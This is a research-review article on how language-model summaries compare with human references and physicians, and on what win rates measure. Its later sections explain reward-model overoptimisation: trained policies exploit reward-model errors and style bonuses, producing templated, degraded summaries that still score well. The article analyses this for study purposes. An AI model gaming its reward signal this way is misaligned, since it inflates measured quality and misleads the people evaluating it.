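The CNNSum references are partly the work of language models, so a reference that beats a model shows what a person can write with help from models. *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan et al., 2024) used several commercial models to write a synopsis of every chapter. Its 23 annotators read the synopses, picked out the main events and wrote a summary in their own words. If two synopses conflicted, the annotators asked a model to find the relevant passage and then corrected the mistake.

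DiverseSumm is harder to explain because its references don't appear to be summaries. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes them as questions and answers, which GPT-3.5-Turbo generated from the articles and people then checked. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), which reuses the dataset, also describes sets of articles with questions attached. These make a good checklist for grading a summary. In the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues say that all their human summaries came from the original datasets, but they don't explain how they got one from DiverseSumm.

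A side experiment in the 2026 study gets around much of this problem. The researchers recruited 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, from the same instructions as the models. The workers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult books, papers and Wikipedia, but not AI tools. Their summaries also beat the models' on content, by slightly more than the original references had on the same documents:

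| Dataset | Source of the original reference | Human lead in informativeness: original, new | Human lead in faithfulness: original, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Annotators using model-written synopses | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.34, 0.38 |
| SciNews | Researchers or their institutions, with editors | 0.34, 0.43 | 0.37, 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | Unclear | 0.38, 0.44 | 0.32, 0.38 |
| VISTA | Authors of the paper | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.29, 0.32 |
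| EurLexSum | Official EU summaries | 0.45, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.44 |

These workers had no inside knowledge of the research and no model-written synopses, so the human lead doesn't depend on either. This is probably the best evidence in the study.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models may have seen the original references in training, and that this had hidden part of the human advantage. This conclusion is less secure, because they replaced only the human summaries. The models were still summarising the same documents, so any benefit from having seen the references would remain. The increases are also small, at 0.03 to 0.09 points, and could be chance with 24 summaries per dataset.

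Some of the novel excerpts exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, which is a lot to read and summarise in two hours, and the paper doesn't give the lengths of the 24 that the workers received. It also doesn't describe any check that workers obeyed the ban on AI tools, though breaking the ban would more likely have narrowed the gap than widened it.

### Other weaknesses of the 2026 study

The selection of raters may have inflated the human summaries' win rates. For each dataset, one expert scored the summaries of 20 documents. Crowd workers then scored the same summaries, and the researchers admitted only workers whose scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on all four qualities. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. The researchers later excluded raters whose scores drifted too far from the others'. This selection partly explains why agreement was so high, at 0.70 to 0.84, compared with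 0.07 for overall preference in the freelance study on the same scale. If an expert preferred the human summaries, the test would have favoured raters who shared that preference. The model judges weren't selected this way and still preferred the human summaries, so the selection can't account for the whole result.

The four fact-checking tools provide weaker evidence than four independent tools would, because they all used GPT-5.4 to split up the claims and assess the evidence, so they could make the same mistakes. The SciNews articles, paper abstracts and EU summaries are also public, so a web search for a claim could return the page it came from. The paper doesn't mention excluding those pages. Checking claims against the source alone avoids this problem, and the humans led on four datasets in that check. On SciNews, however, the human score recovers only with the web search, so the evidence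 that the added background was accurate is weak.

The researchers also didn't correct for length, but this probably didn't help the human writers, because their summaries were shorter than the models' and raters usually favour longer ones. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, and the paper doesn't report how many summaries this limit cut short.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of document is probably the most important difference. A news story usually puts its main facts near the top, so a model that copies well can produce a good 50-word summary. To summarise a novel or a long research paper, a writer has to decide what matters across the whole text. This would explain why freelancers only tied with Instruct Davinci on short news in 2023, while crowd workers beat far stronger models on long and complicated material in 2026. The gap on SciNews also grew with length, which is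 consistent with this explanation. None of the three studies compares 2026 models with good human writers on short news, where the models may well be ahead by now.

The choice of writer also matters. Pu and colleagues used text that people had published for other purposes, and the human text lost heavily. Zhang and colleagues paid for 15 minutes of a writer's time, and the result was a tie. The crowd workers in 2026 had up to two hours and won. Writing time and document type both differed across these studies, so their effects can't be separated.

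Liu and colleagues put more weight on how raters give their judgments, arguing that a fluent style can hide missing content when raters give a single overall preference. That is plausible, but it explains little of the reversal, because their own win rates come from an overall ranking. In the freelance study, raters who scored faithfulness and relevance separately still put the model slightly ahead. Still, the 2026 raters may have given more weight to content in their ranking because they scored the four qualities first.

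Much of the disagreement about accuracy comes from how the studies treat outside knowledge. Pu and colleagues counted every added fact as an error, and added facts made up 71% of the errors in the human summaries. Liu and colleagues accepted an added fact if they could verify it. Either rule can be right, depending on the reader. Someone who wants to understand a discovery benefits from true background, while a lawyer who wants to know what a document contains needs a summary that adds nothing.

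### Doctors against medical models

Models outscore physicians even in medicine, a field where expertise should help most. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests answers to health questions. According to *Medmarks* (2026), most of its conversations are synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote separate grading criteria for each one. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another. HealthBench gives a score rather than a win rate, but physicians also wrote answers, so their scores can be compared with the models'.

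Physicians who wrote without help scored lowest. Those who could see and edit answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring the physicians. National Law Review's *HealthBench* likewise reports that physicians did worse than the most advanced models when unaided but could improve older models' answers.

So in 2024 the doctors still knew things that the models had missed, even though the doctors' own answers scored lower. It is easier to notice a gap in a draft than to think of everything while writing. Gaps matter more under this grading method because an answer earns credit for each criterion it meets. A doctor may give sound advice in three sentences and lose points for leaving out a warning that a longer answer includes. The low scores are therefore better evidence of less complete answers than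 of worse advice.

A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, gave physicians better conditions, with unlimited time, internet access and questions in their own specialties. They scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

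About a third of the examples came from doctors who had looked for weaknesses in the models, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. That selection should, if anything, have lowered the models' scores. But OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own products on it, as *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) points out. The 15-point lead over the physicians shrinks by more than two thirds when GPT-5.4 runs outside the clinicians' product, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does no better than the physicians.

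## What does a win rate of 90% measure?

Unlike HealthBench's scores, a win rate doesn't show how far apart two sets of answers are. A model can reach 90% by being slightly better almost every time or far better most of the time. Inferring answer quality from a win rate requires an assumption about how the judge chooses, and different assumptions lead to very different conclusions.

### From win rates to scores

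Most researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the formula behind OpenAI's reward model. If A beats B with probability $P$, the gap between their scores is

$$s_A - s_B = \ln \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

At 90% there are nine wins for every loss, so the gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Leaderboards often report the same gap in Elo points, a scale from chess on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. A 90% win rate therefore corresponds to a gap of $400 \log_{10} 9$, or about 382 points.

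| Win rate | Odds | Score gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 61% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.45 | 78 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

The 61% and 70% rows are the win rates of OpenAI's smaller and larger feedback models against the Reddit posters. Going from 70% to 90% is a bigger step on this scale (1.35) than going from 50% to 70% (0.85), although both add 20 percentage points.

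The win rate reflects everything that influences the judge, which may include more than quality. Suppose a judge adds a style bonus to each answer's quality, and the model's bonus is always 2.2 points larger than the human's. The model then wins 90% of the time even if the two answers are equally good on every prompt. Many other combinations give the same win rate. The model might have a real quality lead of 0.85, enough to win 70% of the time by itself, plus a style advantage of 1.35. Or the human's answers might be better by 0.4, enough to win 60% of the time on quality alone, while the model has a style advantage of 2.6. The win rate depends only on the sum, so separating quality from style requires other evidence, such as a measurement of the judge's biases or an adjustment for length.

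The conversion also treats the model's lead as the same on every prompt. If a model leads by 5 points on four fifths of the prompts and ties on the rest, it wins just under 90% overall. Its average lead is 4 points, nearly twice what the table gives for 90%.

### How a small lead can win nine times in ten

The Bradley–Terry score has no natural unit. A gap of 2.2 gives odds of 9 to 1, but it doesn't correspond to any number of extra facts or fewer mistakes. The reason is easier to see in an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose that on each prompt the judge perceives some difference in quality between the two answers and picks whichever seems better. If these differences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

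$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The win rate reaches 90% when $\mu$ is 1.28 times $s$.

The win rate depends only on the ratio of the model's average lead to the standard deviation of that lead. If a judge could grade answers on a ten-point scale with perfect precision, a model whose lead averages 2.56 points, with a standard deviation of 2, would win 90% of the time. So would a model whose lead averages 0.13 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, though few readers would notice a lead that small and most would notice the larger one. A tiny advantage can therefore produce a high win rate if it appears on nearly every prompt, as it would for a model that always adds a closing sentence the judge likes.

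Model judges pick winners even when they see little difference between two answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared asking model judges to choose between two answers with asking the same judges to grade each answer out of ten. The average grades differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. The judges still chose winners when they had to, but on questions with nearly equal grades they often reversed their choice when asked again.

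Such reversals can't explain a win rate of 90%, because a judge choosing almost at random would push the rate towards 50%. A rate of 90% over hundreds of prompts means that the judge consistently prefers something about the model's answers. That preference may still be slight, and it may be for something other than quality.

Publishing the average difference in grades beside the win rate lets readers tell a steady lead of a tenth of a point from a lead of two points. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this with scores from 1 to 5. These scores come from the same judge calls as the win rate, so they can contain the same biases.

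Evaluations can also ask annotators how much better the winner is. For *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, annotators could mark an answer as "slightly better" or "much better". The developers counted both as wins after finding that the finer scale did not change the ranking of the models. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it discards the information a reader needs to judge the size of a lead.

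Zhang and Ranganath proved that a form of win rate is the only consistent way to evaluate a model on preference data. Their proof concerns data that record only which of two answers the judge preferred, so there are no margins to report. When the judge has also graded the answers, the proof gives no reason to leave the grades out.

### The best of nine human answers

A person can beat their own work nine times in ten, so a 90% win rate does not by itself show that a model is beyond the range of human ability.

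Suppose a writer drafts ten summaries of a post, and a judge could rank all ten without ties. Pick one draft at random and set it aside. It is as likely as any other to be the best of the ten, so it has one chance in ten of beating all the rest. The best of the other nine therefore beats it 90% of the time. In general, the best of $n$ drafts beats one further draft with probability

$$\frac{n}{n + 1}$$

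*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a language model generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its win rate against one further answer from the same model is at most $n/(n+1)$. The win rate falls below this limit when the model repeats itself, because identical answers tie and a tie counts as half a win. If a model can give only two answers and gives each half the time, even the best of a thousand attempts has a win rate of only 75%. Long texts rarely repeat word for word. If no single answer has more than a 0.1% chance of appearing, the best of nine has a win rate within 0.4 percentage points of 90%.

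The same arithmetic applies when the summaries come from different people. If ten Reddit users had summarised each post, the summary that a judge liked best out of nine would beat the tenth 90% of the time. A model that beats a single Reddit reference at that rate could therefore be writing at the level of the best of nine Reddit users, which is good but well within what people can do. This would be easier to test with several references per post, but the Reddit dataset has only one poster's summary for each. A model at that level would win 75% of comparisons with the best of three human summaries (nine chances out of twelve) and 50% with the best of nine.

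A model could also reach a 90% win rate through consistency alone. Beirami and colleagues analyse a second method, in which a model keeps generating answers until one passes a threshold. If the threshold admits the top fifth of its answers, a selected answer beats a random answer from the same model 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that always wrote as well as the Reddit posters do in their best fifth of summaries would win 90% of the time without ever writing a summary better than their best.

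In all these cases, "best" means whatever the judge ranks highest. In one experiment, Beirami and colleagues scored answers by how short they were. If a judge always preferred the shorter text, the shortest of nine drafts would beat a tenth draft 90% of the time, regardless of quality. WebGPT's reward model picked one answer out of 64. That answer could beat one further answer from the same model up to 98.5% of the time, but only if the judges ranked answers exactly as the reward model did.

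None of this shows that today's models are within the human range. A model whose every answer was better than any human's would also score 90% if the judge got one verdict in ten wrong.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes affect a win rate in opposite ways. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, define the true win rate, $p$, as the share of prompts on which an average human expert would prefer the model's answer. A judge has two accuracies. Let $q_M$ be the share of the model's true wins that the judge gets right, and $q_H$ the share of the human's true wins that the judge gets right. The observed win rate combines the model's wins that the judge recognises with the human's wins that the judge wrongly gives to the model:

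$$\text{observed} = p\,q_M + (1 - p)(1 - q_H)$$

Suppose the model and the human each give the better answer on 50 of 100 prompts, and the judge is right about 98% of the model's wins but wrong about 80% of the human's.

| | Judge picks model | Judge picks human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer truly better | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Human's answer truly better | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

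The observed win rate is 89%, and the true one is 50%. A large style bonus would produce this pattern, because it has little effect when the model's answer is better but reverses many verdicts when the human answer is better. The judge agrees with the experts on 59 of the 100 prompts. From that figure alone, a reader would suspect that the judge is weak but could not tell that nearly all its errors favour the model.

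If the judge is right 75% of the time whichever answer is better, a true win rate of 50% is still observed as 50%, but 90% is observed as 70% and 100% as 75%. Evenly spread errors therefore make a strong model look weaker. In general, if a judge is better than chance, the observed rate can't be higher than $q_M$, the share of the model's true wins that the judge recognises. An observed 90% therefore requires a judge who recognises at least 90% of those wins, and the true win rate behind it then depends mostly on how well the same judge recognises the human's true wins.

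A judge can also overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with accuracies of 90% and 70%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. For the judge in the table, the crossover is at about 98%, so almost any model would look better than it is.

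If both accuracies are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + q_H - 1}{q_M + q_H - 1}$$

For the judge in the table, this gives $(0.89 + 0.20 - 1)/(0.98 + 0.20 - 1) = 0.09/0.18$, or 50%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges under the same name.

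The denominator is Youden's $J$, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error. In the example $J$ is 0.18, so an observed rate of 91% instead of 89% would raise the estimate of the true rate from 50% to 61%.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Researchers estimate a judge's two accuracies by calibrating it against people, who judge a sample of the same pairs. The researchers measure how often the model judge agreed when people preferred the model's answer and, separately, when they preferred the human's. They then use these two rates to correct the win rate on the full set of prompts.

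Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate six models' win rates and treated the human votes as the truth. The correction, calibrated on a tenth of the votes, moved the average error towards zero for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals included the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

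Gao and colleagues instead handle the uncertainty by drawing 10,000 plausible sets of values for the observed rate and the two accuracies, calculating the true win rate from each set, and taking the average or most common result. They also pool several judges. On six datasets of stories, summaries and answers to instructions, their methods brought the estimates closer to the human win rates.

With a poor judge, calibration can waste the human labels. Suppose people label 200 pairs to calibrate the judge in the table, which then evaluates an unlimited number of prompts. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate is 50%, with a margin of about 23 points either way. If the researchers used the human labels alone and counted how often people preferred the model in those 200 pairs, the margin would be about 7 points. The calibrated judge would need roughly eleven times as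 many labels to match that.

Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge does better than direct human evaluation with the same number of labels. If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is better, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the true win rate is 50%, and about 93% of the time when the true win rate is 90%. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier to judge.

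The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the test prompts as on the labelled ones. This can fail when the answers differ in length, style or subject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make the error larger when researchers calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for another. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so the models' true accuracies were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of Mistral Large, one of the judges, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. Mistral Large was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J$ of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), so one set of judge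 accuracies couldn't fit both models.

Fiedler found a safer method, which starts from human labels for each model separately and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. As the judge gets worse, the method relies more on the labels. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing $J$ for each model and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

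Calibrating a judge for comparisons with human references requires people to label pairs containing the model's answers and the specific references used in the evaluation. A judge's accuracy on pairs of chatbot answers may not carry over to pairs in which a Reddit user wrote one of the answers. Even a perfect calibration recovers only the win rate that the human labelers would have given. If they, like the judge, prefer longer summaries, the corrected win rate still includes that preference.

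### Why high win rates separate strong models poorly

Once models beat a reference 90% of the time, it becomes a poor way to compare them with one another. Suppose model B scores 0.2 points higher than model A, or about 35 Elo points. If A wins 50% of its comparisons with the reference, B wins 55%, but if A wins 90%, B wins only 91.7%.

Prompts on which both models win, or both lose, don't show which model is better. If model A loses on 10% of prompts and model B on 8.3%, their results can differ on at most 18.3% of prompts. If their losses are independent, their results differ on about 17% of prompts, compared with about 50% for two models with win rates near 50%.

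*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many informative prompts a study needs, meaning prompts on which the two models' results differ. If the better model wins 55% of these prompts, as B does here, a study needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard one-sided test. Getting that many takes about 1,230 prompts in total when the models' overall win rates are near 50%, and about 3,700 when they are near 90%.

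Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied the same problem with a model as the fixed opponent. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing. This produced more than 866,000 verdicts and a full ranking from each judge. They then checked how well comparisons with a single opponent could reproduce the full ranking.

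Middling opponents produced the rankings closest to the full ranking. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.82 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly every model beat, was almost as bad an opponent, at 0.83. A Reddit summary that loses nine times in ten is a poor opponent for much the same reason.

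The judge's errors lower the ceiling further. If a judge recognises only 92% of a model's true wins, no model can score above 92%, and the difference between a very good model and a nearly perfect one shrinks to a point or two. A move from 90% to 92% could then reflect a real improvement, a better fit with the judge's preferences or chance in the sampling. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing models directly when there are only two or three, and otherwise choosing a middling opponent. They make an exception where a study has a natural baseline. Human references are the natural baseline for testing whether a model beats the people who wrote them, but not for finding the best model.

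### Where one score per model fails

Converting a win rate into a score is most useful when scores from different comparisons can be combined, as the Bradley–Terry model allows. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This rule is part of a broader principle, the choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available.

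The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between either recording and a different piece depends more on taste.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million votes on Chatbot Arena. They added a multiplier, $k$, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

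$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

With $k$ fixed at 1 for unrelated models, $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern. These figures exclude ties, which are also more common between related models. Counting a tie as half a win, as most studies do, reduces $k$ to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

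One explanation, based on Thurstone's model, is that related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts and to write in similar ways, so the difference in quality between their answers varies less. When that difference has a smaller standard deviation, the same average lead produces a higher win rate. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, but they couldn't establish the cause.

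The correction can make a large difference when converting a win rate to a rating gap. With the multiplier of 1.37, a 90% win rate for a new version over its predecessor corresponds to a gap of 1.6 points, or 279 Elo points, instead of 382. The correction hardly affects the order of a leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models. In the 2024 data, it moved no model by more than 8 Elo points. But to measure how often one model beats another, it is better to compare the two directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off however many votes there were.

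Bakshi and colleagues also reanalysed 177,467 of the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. They set $k$ to 1 for pairs with one human and one model summary and measured other pairs against that. For two summaries from the same model, $k$ was 1.17, so a gap that gives a 90% win rate between a human and a model would give about 93%. But $k$ fell to 1.02 within the data that OpenAI used mainly for training and 1.08 within the data it used mainly for evaluation, and both confidence intervals included 1. More similar summaries also produced less decisive verdicts, the opposite of the pattern on Chatbot Arena. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

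The reanalysis therefore gives no reason to revise the 2020 win rates. It also can't establish the right conversion for comparisons between people and models, because it uses those comparisons as its unit. It's still an open question whether verdicts between two models and verdicts between a model and a person fit on one scale. This affects any estimate that combines the two, such as the estimate that WebGPT's demonstrators would beat the top Reddit answers about 64% of the time, which combines each group's results against the model. If two human answers to the same question resemble each other more than either resembles the model's, the true figure could be further from 50%.

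## How do training and length push win rates towards 90%?

Reported win rates over the Reddit posters' summaries rose from about 61% in a 2023 study to more than 90% in 2026. The references still came from the same collection of posts, but the models, the source of the training labels and the judges all changed. Some of the rise reflects better summaries. Some may also come from longer summaries and from training a model on the verdicts of the same judge that later evaluates it.

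### From 61% to 91%

The 61% comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as the 2020 study: a high reward, minus a penalty for straying from the supervised model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best meets this objective is

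$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for post $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every summary of a given post, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so that term cancels:

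$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ until this formula predicts the labelers' choices. It makes the preferred summary more likely and the other less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

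Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the human comparisons from the 2020 study. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the posters' own about 61% of the time. The same model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used in 2020, reached 57%. The series therefore begins with a fall from the 70% that OpenAI's own model of similar size had scored with human labelers.

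In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) asked whether a language model could replace the people who supply preferences. They trained one version of PaLM 2 XS, a small model, on OpenAI's human comparisons (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and another on the preferences of a much larger model, PaLM 2 L (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). Human raters preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the posters' 80% of the time and the RLAIF model's 79% of the time. The RLAIF result is useful because the raters had not supplied the training labels, so it shows that a model trained on another model's preferences can write summaries that people like too.

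Ono and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training data for their 3-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5 3B, and to evaluate the policy. GPT-4.1 Nano chose between two summaries of each of about 116,000 posts. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy trained against the reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policy's summaries with the posters'. The policy reached a win rate of 91.2% with the researchers' new method, SignCert-PO. The new method accounts for very little of that figure, because a standard reinforcement learning method, Dr.GRPO, reached 89.9% in the same setup.

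| Method and year | Model | Source of preferences | Judge | Win rate over posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO, 2020 | OpenAI model, 6.7B | Contractors | Contractors | 70% |
| Reward model and PPO, 2023 | GPT-J, 6B | The 2020 contractors | GPT-4 | 57% |
| DPO, 2023 | GPT-J, 6B | The 2020 contractors | GPT-4 | 61% |
| RLHF, 2024 | PaLM 2 XS | The 2020 contractors | Human raters | 80% |
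| RLAIF, 2024 | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 L | Human raters | 79% |
| Dr.GRPO, 2026 | Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 89.9% |
| SignCert-PO, 2026 | Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 91.2% |

No two studies in the table share both a model and a judge, so the table can't show how much summaries improved between 2020 and 2026. High win rates in papers on preference training may also come from comparisons with models trained in other ways, rather than with human writers. *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports that its method is superior to existing training methods.

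### When more training makes summaries worse

Every reward model overrates some texts, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will learn to produce them. Overoptimisation is continuing to train after the reward model's score stops tracking real quality.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the penalty for straying from the supervised model, and had human labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labelers' preference for the summaries fell.

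The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the supervised model by its KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the reward formula over the policy's own summaries. The divergence was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model and about 250 for the most heavily trained policy whose summaries they published. Spread evenly over a 40-token summary, a divergence of 14 means each token is about 1.4 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model, and a divergence of 250 means each is about 500 times as likely.

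The published summaries are strange. One poster wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", mentions harm to his fitness and ends by asking for a change of "policy". Summaries about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow almost the same template, with the same misspellings, and end in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The reward model had probably learned that good summaries of these posts often mention consequences and ask for advice, and the policy then added both to every summary.

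Ono and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. For this model, the judge was Skywork, a public reward model that is larger than the policy and had also labelled the training pairs. Such a judge is called a gold reward model because it stands in for true human preference. Under Dr.GRPO, the policy's win rate over the posters rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training, while the score from the smaller reward model used in training kept rising. Under DPO, the win rate declined much less, from 52.3% to 49.2%. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy can still exploit errors in the reward implied by its own probabilities.

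SignCert-PO tries to prevent the collapse by ignoring the reward model where its verdict is fragile. For each post, the policy writes eight summaries. Training makes a summary more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Call the difference from the average $A_j$. If the reward model puts a bad summary on the wrong side of the average, training reinforces it. The method therefore calculates how large a change in the reward model's last layer would reverse the sign of $A_j$:

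$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

$h_j$ is the list of numbers that represents the summary inside the reward model, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average representation. The method then multiplies $A_j$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If $\Delta_j$ is four times $\epsilon$, the summary keeps three quarters of its influence. If $\Delta_j$ equals $\epsilon$, the summary has no influence, and if $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the summary pushes training in the opposite direction.

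With this change, Pythia 1B peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. But an example in the paper suggests that a model can beat the posters' own summaries on most prompts and still write poorly. The poster, a 17-year-old, had given a girl the impression that he wanted to date her and didn't know how to let her down. He summarized this in two plain sentences. The SignCert-PO version is a string of fragments that includes "Am I overthinking this? Advice on letting down?" and ends with "Help!" Skywork scored it far above the Dr.GRPO version but below the poster's.

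### What a judge can miss when it also supplied the labels

A judge that supplied the training labels can detect some kinds of overoptimisation but not others. Take the judge's score again as quality $q$ plus a style bonus $b$. A reward model trained on the judge's choices learns an imperfect copy:

$$\text{judge} = q + b, \qquad \text{reward model} = q + b + e$$

Training against the reward model raises all three terms wherever it can. If the policy exploits the copying error $e$ at the expense of quality, the judge rates its answers lower, as happened with Pythia 1B. But if the policy learns to collect the bonus $b$, the judge counts that as an improvement, and only a judge with different tastes could show that quality had not improved. The same is true of human judges. The contractors who supplied OpenAI's comparisons also evaluated the final models, so any taste they shared affects both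 the comparisons and the evaluations.

In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the result. Its judgments also guided the choice of training settings, because Ono and colleagues selected each method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts. Selecting settings this way usually raises the final win rate a little, even when the judge is fair.

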